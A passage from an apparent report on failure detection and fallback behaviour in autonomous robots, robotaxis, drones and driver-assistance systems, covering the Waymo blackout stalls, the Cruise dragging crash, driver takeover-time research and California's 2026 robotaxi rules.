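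These figures include time but not damage. Suppose each failure also did damage equivalent to five resets, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it. Stopping a doomed run would then save about 5.2 resets. A needless stop would lose about 2.0 instead of 1.2, because the fresh attempt might itself fail and cause damage. The break-even false-alarm rate for OpenVLA-OFT would rise from 3% to about 41%. RESCUE is therefore strong evidence against stopping a robot merely to save time, but weak evidence against stopping it near a person. Its finding about late alarms is more troubling for safety, because an alarm that comes after the damage can't prevent it. However, all the failures were simulated timeouts, and a physical robot might have more or fewer chances to recover.

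Shen and colleagues report that Soddy, Ganesan and their co-authors also predicted failures early, in a model called MemoryVLA, but that none of the four interventions they tried reliably improved its success rate. The work appears in *Predictable Before Action, Resistant to Correction*, a 2026 workshop paper.

RoboHarness-Zero is the main counterexample. When progress stalls, the supervising model first rewords the instruction and, if that fails, briefly moves the arm itself. In 200 simulated kitchen scenes, this raised the success rate of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 from 57.5% to 70.5%. Of the 85 scenes that had failed without supervision, 37 now succeeded, while 11 of the 115 that had succeeded now failed. Repeating the original instruction at fixed intervals gave a success rate of 56.5%, so most of the gain depended on judging progress and intervening.

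Recovery was still the weak point. When the supervisor only reworded the instruction, 19 of 31 runs succeeded, compared with 20 of 65 when it moved the arm, though it generally moved the arm after harder failures. The supervisor would also help less with a better robot. If a model already succeeded in 950 of 1,000 runs, rescuing 43.5% of its failures would add about 22 successes, so the supervisor could spoil only about 2% of the existing successes before it did more harm than good.

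A detector might help more if it also predicted the kind of failure, since a loose grip and a wrong target need different corrections. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) demonstrates this in simulation and on a physical robot, where a warning of a bad grasp triggers a correction before the gripper fails. This proof of concept does not measure how often such corrections work.

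### Driving

All of these detectors monitored robots that grasp or push things, so their results don't directly show how often a car's perception software could detect its own errors in time. In the earlier example of the child 20 m ahead, the car has only about 0.4 s to start braking, so a monitor that sums its scores over several seconds would be too slow.

Rare failures are also a harder problem on the road. If a car passed 1,000 objects an hour and its detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them as uncertain, the car would slow down or brake unnecessarily about once an hour.

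In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept changing its label for the woman for several seconds before impact, which shows that a usable sign of failure can exist. Whether an alarm based on such changes would have been practical depends on how often the software also relabeled harmless objects, which is impossible to tell from a single crash.

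## When stopping causes harm

Even an early alarm helps only if the response to it is safe. Stopping can cause harm, though it is the usual response because a machine at rest can't run into anyone. A stopped car can keep an ambulance from reaching a patient, and a drone falls if it stops its motors in flight.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi services, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

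Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

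The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two for every car in the area. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at a substation. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

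Some invented numbers help explain why the cars asked whether a light was dark. Suppose one traffic light in 5,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and the car recognises every dark light but also mistakes one working light in 1,000 for a dark one, perhaps because of glare. Only about one in six of the lights that look dark to the car really are, so a car that never asked would usually be wrong when it treated a light as dark, and could cross on red. In a blackout that darkens 30% of the lights, more than 99% of those that look dark really are. Asking whether a light is dark therefore adds a lot of safety on an ordinary day but very little in a blackout, when the answer takes longest. An assistant can also check whether the junction is safe to enter, which remains useful in a blackout.

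Waymo has since changed its software along these lines. Its director of product management told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at traffic lights that have lost power don't need to contact remote assistance (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

The 7,000 crossings are weaker support for this change than they seem, because assistants presumably confirmed some of them. Even 7,000 unaided crossings without a crash would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one crash in 2,300. At that rate, replacing all 1,593 long stops with unaided crossings would cause 0.7 crashes on average. That risk may be acceptable to keep a city's streets open in an emergency, but the crossings that prompted a request were probably harder than the rest, so their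 crash rate could be higher.

The cars could also have waited somewhere less risky than the traffic lane. When Waymo suspended its service that evening, it directed the fleet to pull over and park, so at least some cars were able to leave the lane.

### Criticism from Smith and Koopman

Smith wrote that the traffic jams show why the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. A dark traffic light causes no fault in the car, so under Smith's stricter definition a stop in the junction would count as a failure. A minimum standard would keep engineers from counting a car as safe while it was still in the junction, though it would not tell them how to get it out.

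Before Waymo published its account, Smith had suggested that the mobile network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the assistants' suggestions, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account fits the last of these best, although a staff shortage would also explain it. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answer requests matters. If ten cars are stuck in a line, clearing the tenth achieves nothing until the first has moved.

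Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was more worried about the next emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he argues that regulators should now demand some proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, and that operators should need additional permits as their fleets grow. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), he also calls for mock disaster drills with city officials.

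The software change doesn't fully address Koopman's point, because it depends on Waymo being able to message its cars, and an earthquake could cut the mobile network along with the power. A car that receives no message may go back to requesting confirmation that it can't receive. A more robust design would let the car infer an outage from what it detects, for example after passing several unlit traffic lights in a row.

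### The Cruise crash

The blackout suggests that a car should get out of the lane before it waits for help. But two years earlier, also in San Francisco, a robotaxi severely injured a woman by automatically moving out of its lane.

The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. After the crash on 2 October 2023, Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the two firms' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

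| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal; the Cruise car is moving at 9 km/h and accelerating |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and soon stops in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it; the car is moving at 30 km/h |
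| −0.25 s | The Cruise car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, with her still underneath |

Exponent found that the car would have avoided the first collision if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane. From 30 km/h, braking at 9 m/s² takes about 3.8 m, which left the car 2.8 m, or a third of a second, to respond. The car took 0.53 s to send the braking command. Almost five seconds before the impact, its software had also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility.

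After hitting the pedestrian, the car stopped, then dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h while pulling over to the kerb. Pulling over was its pre-set manoeuvre for reaching a minimal risk condition, and the car began it because its collision detector had registered a side impact instead of a frontal one. The software diagnosed impacts using tracking data from just before contact. The car last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 s before contact, and by then she was so close that its bodywork hid much of her from the lidar.

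The manoeuvre also had little benefit, because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. It had failed to identify this because of a location error, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped early only because her body made a wheel spin, which triggered a mode for impaired vehicles. If the wheel had not spun, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m.

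It would have been safer for the car to stay where it was. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found the car could have made an emergency stop in place. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within 5 s of the impact, about 3 s after it had moved off again. They could see the pedestrian on the bonnet in the delayed video and hear the bumps. If the car had waited a few seconds, they would have had a chance to prevent the dragging. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

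Koopman warns that both parts of the investigation probably show Cruise in the most favourable light, because Cruise paid for them and hoped to win back its permits. That makes the findings against the company more credible.

Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have chosen such a hasty manoeuvre because its cars had repeatedly blocked traffic that summer and the company was under heavy criticism for it. This is speculation about motive, but a rule that clears the lane faster does leave less time to check what is under the car. Koopman proposes that no vehicle should move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including underneath it, even if traffic has to wait.

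One rule can cover both San Francisco cases if it accounts for whether the car has hit something. A car that has touched nothing and is only unsure about a traffic light should leave the lane if the way is clear. But a car that has just hit something it can't identify should stay still, because moving could do far more harm than blocking the lane.

### Drones that switched off in flight

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones fell to the ground during testing in Pendleton, Oregon. DroneXL (2025) reports that one had dropped a package and climbed to 217 feet (66 m) when it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet (56 m). Nobody was hurt.

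According to press accounts, false altitude readings caused the software to register the drones as landed and switch off the motors, as it would on the ground. The NTSB's record for one of the crashes (WPR25LA063), reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, supports the central part of this account. It gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. The role of rain is more doubtful. Bloomberg reported that it had interfered with the lidar sensors, but Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

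Switching off the motors is a sensible way to stop a drone on the ground, where spinning propellers can injure anyone nearby. If the motors are switched off at 66 m, the drone falls for 3.7 s and hits the ground at roughly 130 km/h, ignoring air resistance. A rule to pause when unsure would not have helped if the software registered a landing without recording any uncertainty.

The alternative was to keep the motors running until a second source confirmed the landing. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs under the drone, called squat switches, that backed up its lidar, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* says the switches physically confirmed a landing. If the MK30 had needed signals from both lidar and squat switches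 before it cut the power, a false altitude reading alone could not have brought it down.

Requiring two signals means that a stuck switch would leave the propellers turning after a real landing. But that failure happens on the ground, where the drone can sound a warning and an operator can intervene. The drone could not recover from the shutdown in flight, so the software should have required much stronger evidence before stopping the propellers. A plausibility check might also have caught the error if the false reading appeared suddenly, because no drone can descend 66 m in an instant.

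### Legged robots that fall when the power goes off

Legged robots have a similar problem much closer to people. A two-legged robot can fall when an emergency stop cuts its power, because it lacks the heavy base that, along with brakes, holds a factory arm in place.

What happens when the power goes off depends on its joints. If they turn freely, the knees fold and the body drops. A free fall from a hip height of 0.9 m takes about 0.4 s. If brakes lock the joints, a robot standing squarely on both feet may stay up like a statue. In mid-stride, though, its weight is often beyond the edge of the supporting foot, and it starts to topple. For a slow start and a small lean, the distance x between its centre of mass and that edge grows as

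x(t) = x₀·cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(h/g)

Here x₀ is the distance when the joints lock, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². With h at 0.9 m, τ is 0.3 s. A robot whose centre of mass starts 5 cm beyond the edge is about 14 cm beyond it after half a second, and any walking speed makes it fall sooner. If a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a uniform pole, its head hits the ground at about 25 km/h. The robot can strike anyone within 1.7 m, including a person who pressed the emergency button because it had come too close.

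A safer stop usually keeps the power on while the robot takes another step or two, and cuts it only after the robot kneels or sits. This requires working motors and balance software. If the balance software is faulty, cutting the power immediately may still be the better choice, but the robot then needs enough space around it to fall.

Existing standards don't cover this hazard well. According to a proposal for a new standard on the website of MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, the ISO standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots excludes industrial sites.

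ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, an early version that national experts review before wider consultation. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover a humanoid robot in a home. A second part, on how to integrate such robots into a workplace, will follow.

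### Obstruction beyond the blackout

Waymo's software change dealt with dark traffic lights, but its cars have since become stranded for other reasons. Correcting one cause at a time leaves the fleet exposed to other unusual events. On 4 July 2026, dozens of cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody reported any injuries. In November, several cars stalled when heavy rain flooded city streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

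Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, argue that the fallback itself is the problem. A minimal risk condition relies on the surroundings adapting to a stationary vehicle, and at an emergency scene they often can't. In one case, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance until first responders steered it away. In another, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood, where the streets are narrow. Several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather, as their safety response required, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

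Tandon and colleagues want vehicles to follow directions from people with authority over traffic, such as a police officer waving cars through. They cite a neural network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 s to decide, but only under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Smoke, rain or an improvised signal could make it much less reliable. A car that follows gestures also has to determine whether the person giving them has authority.

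The study shows that harmful stops happen, but not how often. It lists eleven entries, five of them from a single legislative hearing in 2024, and describes the list as a small sample. Four of the entries involve the opposite failure, in which a vehicle moved when it should have stayed put or stayed out of an area, for example by driving away from officers during a police stop. The study also presents the Cruise crash as a sudden stop that caused more harm, although the dragging happened because the car started moving again after it stopped.

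Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, notes that regulations require a vehicle to aim for a minimal risk condition but barely cover how it gets out of one. Someone has to decide, based on a health check, whether a stopped vehicle should stay on the shoulder, rejoin traffic or drive in a limited mode to a better place. The Cruise car made this decision by itself a twentieth of a second after stopping. Brettin considers it technically feasible to automate more of the decision, but expects outside help to be indispensable at least while such vehicles are being introduced.

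### California's 2026 rules

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that address several failures seen in the blackout. Since 1 July, operators have had to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever their vehicles are on public roads, and staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. First responders beside a car must also be able to speak to such staff within 30 seconds. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car and follow first responders' instructions.

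Emergency officials can now declare an area off limits by electronic message. An operator then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The deadline applies to sending the instruction, not to clearing the streets, and a robotaxi stuck behind a stalled one cannot leave even if the instruction is sent on time.

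Operators must also report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or was one of several stranded together. The California State Assembly cites the blackout as an example of why these reports are needed. But the definition covers only a driverless vehicle that stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for half an hour, then drives on after a remote assistant answers its request, would not seem to qualify. On that reading, the 63 known retrievals would have counted if the cars were in a travel lane, but most of the 1,593 long stops would have gone unreported. A time limit would close this gap, for instance by including any stop in a lane that lasts more than two minutes.

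Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it did rarely. The new rules also let it shrink a fleet, limit its hours, area or types of road, or require a person in the car. Police officers can issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the rules specify no penalty.

In November 2026, the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California freeways. The company said the order followed "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Restricting one type of road lets the service continue on others.

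The July gridlock happened three days after the telephone rule took effect. San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for further statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Answering calls quickly helps to move cars that are already in the way, but it does not keep dozens of them from converging on a crowd.

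### Delay weighed against collisions avoided

The main defence of cautious stopping is that most of the harms it causes are delay and obstruction, whereas the collisions it prevents can kill. Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that Waymo points to data showing its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. The California State Assembly notes that, across all companies, US regulators had received reports of 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths since 2021, and that only seven of the injury crashes were serious. Those figures are totals, not rates, so they cannot show by themselves that the cars are safer than human drivers.

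The reply can be strong, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout held up 20 people for ten minutes. Those people would have lost about 5,300 hours in total, or seven months. Even if an hour in traffic were as bad as losing an hour of life, preventing the death of one person with 40 years left to live would outweigh the delays from more than 60 such blackouts.

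The calculation leaves out delays to ambulances. A 40-minute delay is likely to be fatal for a patient whose heart has stopped, and one such death would count for more than all the time lost in traffic. The balance therefore depends on a few rare cases, and the City of San Francisco told the Public Utilities Commission that its records cannot fully show how the stalled cars affected emergency response.

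Stops can also cause collisions. The California State Assembly cites a study in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022. Federal regulators investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard unnecessarily, and closed the case once the company changed its software. Crash statistics may therefore already include some of the harm from unnecessary stops.

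The reply also rests on the wrong comparison. Robotaxis may well prevent many crashes over a year of ordinary driving, which is a reason to have them, but it doesn't justify letting them stop in junctions. Whether a particular stop is justified depends only on how much harm it prevents compared with the other actions the car could take at that moment. If a car at a dark traffic light can safely reach the kerb, it can wait there for the answer to its query and leave room for the ambulance.

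## Whether people can take over in time

Whether a car can safely hand over control at motorway speed depends on how quickly people can start driving again, because it can't wait as long as they need to respond, as it could at the kerb. Researchers have measured these takeover times in well over a hundred experiments, most of them since 2015.

### Typical takeover times

Takeover time is measured from the takeover request, or from the moment the hazard appears if the car makes no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60 s countdown.

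Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 values to separate the influences on takeover time. Its baseline is a driver in a level 3 car who is looking at a screen with both hands free, hears an alert, and has at most 8 s before a collision, with no other traffic to consider. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
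|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Driver is holding a phone or other device | 2.71 s |
| Alert makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver has to allow for other traffic | 2.58 s |
| Alert also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Level 2 car, whose driver should be watching the road | 1.62 s |
| Collision is 8 to 15 s away | 2.75 s |
| No collision is in prospect, or it is at least 15 s away | 3.43 s |

The effects multiply in this model, so a driver who is holding a phone and also has to allow for traffic would take about 3.25 s.

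Some studies compared two conditions directly, which is better evidence of cause and effect. In these, using a handheld device added 1.33 s to takeover time on average, and having eyes closed before the request added 1.19 s, though few studies tested closed eyes. Drivers were a full second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

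In a later meta-regression of 51 studies, summarised by the Greek road-safety observatory NRSO, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis likewise found that alerts shorten takeover time and that each extra second of time budget lengthens it by 1.8%. But they associated heavier traffic with faster takeovers and urgent requests with slower ones, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found.

In direct comparisons, adding traffic slowed drivers by about half a second, which favours Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. The two analyses may disagree about urgency because they define it differently. Zhang and colleagues classified urgency largely by the time left before a collision, while the later analysis treats the time budget as a separate factor, so its "urgent" label may reflect something else, such as a more confusing situation.

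### The slowest drivers

The slowest responses matter more for safety than the average. Most takeover times cluster at the fast end, but some are much longer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that a time budget based on the average would leave slower drivers too little time.

One experiment in the review, by Körber and colleagues, gave drivers 7 s to avoid an obstacle. Younger drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 s on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.17 s. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for reaction times, about 1% would not have responded within the 7 s. Many others would have had only a second or two left to steer around the obstacle.

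The worst cases are probably worse than the reported takeover times suggest. Zhang and colleagues point out that the averages usually leave out drivers who never reacted. They also note that a driver might be asleep in fewer than one handover in 100,000, which is too rare to measure in an experiment with a few dozen alert volunteers. Even if all 4,556 participants had each taken over once without a failure, the result would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to one in 1,500.

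### Why more time goes with slower takeovers

Drivers with a longer time budget respond later, by an average of 1.35 s in studies that compared a large budget with a small one. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver 3 s from a collision grabs the wheel, whereas the same driver with 15 s can check the mirrors and adjust the seat first.

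Another reason is that a short time budget keeps slow responses out of the data, because nobody can take over 5 s after a request if the car crashes after 3 s. A longer budget allows those responses.

The review by Liang and colleagues lists an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024) that tested four time budgets at 60 km/h. Subtracting the average takeover time from each budget gives the time left to deal with the hazard. A slower takeover can therefore be safer if a longer budget leaves the driver more time after it.

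| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.9 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.0 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.5 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.9 s |

Increasing the warning time from 3 s to 7 s delayed the takeover by less than a second, so drivers had three more seconds to act after taking over. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a short takeover time as a design target. They recommend longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles so that the car can issue the takeover request earlier.

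Researchers disagree about whether drivers can be given too much time to take over. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes first improve with more time and then slowly get worse, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm or go back to what they were doing. There is good evidence for the improvement but less for the later decline, and much of the evidence for the decline concerns comfort and efficiency rather than crashes. Wu and colleagues recommended the longest time they tested, and in another study older drivers preferred 45 s to 15 s.

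### Hands on the wheel

A driver can have both hands on the wheel without knowing what is ahead. According to Liang and colleagues, the time people take to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, which suggests the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore count a takeover only from the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

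Drivers may respond badly even when they act deliberately. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Sekadakis and Yannis also link shorter takeover times to harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. Emergencies produce both fast responses and crashes, so the faster takeovers may not have caused the crashes.

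The way a driver takes control also matters. *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 people taking over with the pedals, the steering wheel or a button. On the final run, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane on a curve, 5 s ahead at 110 km/h. Takeovers were generally faster and safer with the pedals, while drivers using the button took longest and came closest to a collision. A likely reason is that braking immediately slows the car, whereas pressing a button only ends the automation. Only ten drivers used each method in the crash scenario, so the result is tentative.

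### Another 5 to 6 seconds

After taking over, the driver still has to carry out a manoeuvre. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied this remaining time, which they call the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

In a driving simulator, 57 people did a memory task on a screen while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. When the car was 7 s away from an accident blocking the lane, it signalled them to take over, and they had to change lanes to get past. Each person did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and different memory tasks.

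None of the drivers crashed. Those with a buffer of 5 to 6 s braked and steered more gently, stayed further from the obstacle, felt less at risk and were more satisfied with their driving than those with shorter buffers. Drivers tended to rush or overreact when the necessary manoeuvre took less than a second.

The experiment supports a generous margin, but it doesn't establish that 5 to 6 s is best. The time budget was always 7 s, so drivers had a buffer of 5 to 6 s only if they took over within 1 to 2 s. Those drivers may have done better because they were more skilled or more alert, or because the situation was easier. The experiment also couldn't show whether a buffer of 8 or 10 s would have been better, because every buffer was shorter than 7 s.

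The drivers themselves wanted more time. A straight line described their preferences well:

preferred time budget = 0.86·T + 6.14 s

Here T is the typical takeover time of a group of drivers. A group that takes over in 2 s would like about 7.9 s in total, and one that takes 5 s would like about 10.4 s. At 130 km/h, a car travels almost 380 m in 10.4 s. A car can often give that much notice of a planned event, but not of a sudden one. Liang and colleagues intend their method only for situations that aren't time-critical. They write that the automation has to act immediately when another vehicle suddenly cuts in.

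### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. People in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them, which could make them slower than they would be on the road. Other features of the experiments probably make drivers faster. The 57 drivers in the buffer study practised for ten minutes and then received each request to take over 30 to 60 s after the automation started. The owner of a level 3 car might receive their first urgent request late at night, after months of uneventful trips, while using a laptop.

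The 2026 review calculates an average takeover time of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported on real roads. But the manufacturers were testing automated cars with trained drivers who were watching for problems, so the average is weak evidence of how quickly a passenger absorbed in a film could take over.

Martens and Zhang (2020) stress in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers, which do not show up in averages. Simulators are good for comparing designs, such as a sound with a silent message, but they can't show how often a handover will fail among millions of owners. Two sets of crashes with level 2 systems give a better idea of what such failures look like.

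### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling in eastern China, killing three people. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a level 2 system for motorways. Roadworks had closed the carriageway, and barriers diverted traffic to the other side.

Xiaomi published data from the car three days later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
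| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | It warns of an obstacle and begins to slow from 116 km/h |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, braking and steering left |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last confirmed speed is about 97 km/h |

The alert therefore came roughly 2 to 4 s before impact. The driver responded in about 1 s, which was very fast by the standards of the experiments, but this left only 1 to 3 s to avoid the barrier.

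At those speeds, the car covered about 60 to 120 m between the alert and the barrier. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes firmly, at 7 m/s², needs about 106 m to stop from 116 km/h, so even that response might not have been enough. The driver actually braked more gently, pressing the pedal about a third of the way. Xiaomi also said that the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, so the driver had little help from that separate safety system.

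An alert that comes 2 to 4 s before impact helps only drivers who already know what is happening. Xiaomi's system is level 2, so the driver is supposed to watch the road and shouldn't need an alert, but that is therefore a weak argument for the system's safety.

China's industry ministry responded the following month by telling carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, and to test software updates properly before sending them to customers' cars, Reuters reported. In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for level 2 systems, due to apply from 2027, that would require cars to check that drivers are holding the wheel and watching the road. Checking the eyes as well as the hands is an improvement, but neither the instructions nor the draft standard gives drivers more time to react after a late alert.

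### Tesla's driver assistance

In the United States, NHTSA investigated crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, also a level 2 system, hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In the 16 crashes it reported on in June 2022, Autopilot stopped controlling the car on average less than one second before impact, too late for almost any driver to do anything useful.

The late disengagement mattered less, however, than the drivers' failure to act earlier. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of 8 s. In the 11 crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 s before impact. Like the inattentive operator in the Uber crash, these drivers had time to act. All 11 cars had registered the driver's hands on the wheel, which met the car's test of attention. Passing that test therefore did not show that a driver was ready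 to respond.

NHTSA's reporting rules cover any crash in which driver assistance was on during the preceding 30 s, so a crash still counts if Autopilot switches off just before it. Some critics suspected that Autopilot was designed to switch off to keep crashes out of the statistics, but NHTSA's findings don't establish a motive.

When NHTSA closed the wider investigation in April 2024, it had identified 211 frontal crashes in which an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen its checks that drivers were paying attention, and NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

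These crashes are evidence that it is risky to rely on a person to supervise a system that usually performs well. They are weaker evidence about level 3, where the car has to drive safely without supervision until the person responds.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

If a car stops before requesting remote assistance, the remote assistant has enough time to respond. The assistant can still give the wrong answer, as happened in Austin, Texas.

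NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first, and three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

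A self-driving Waymo sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No." The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer.

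The car had already selected the safe action and was under no time pressure. It requested help from a person, whose answer made its behaviour worse. The car could not easily catch the mistake because it had requested help with something its own system was uncertain about. Its sensors could still detect a child in the road, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child may run out from behind the bus too late for anyone to stop.

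A better rule would guard more strongly against the agent wrongly answering "No", which could lead to a child's death, than against a wrong "Yes", which makes the car wait a little longer. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm a "No", or have the car stay put for as long as its own software gives a substantial probability that the signals are on. Both would cause some needless waiting. The backlog during the San Francisco blackout did so on a much larger scale, but a stopped school bus normally moves on within a minute or so.

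### The recall and the new inquiry

Waymo's trouble with school buses began before the Austin incident and had more than one cause. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo drove around a bus that was letting children off. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened. Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

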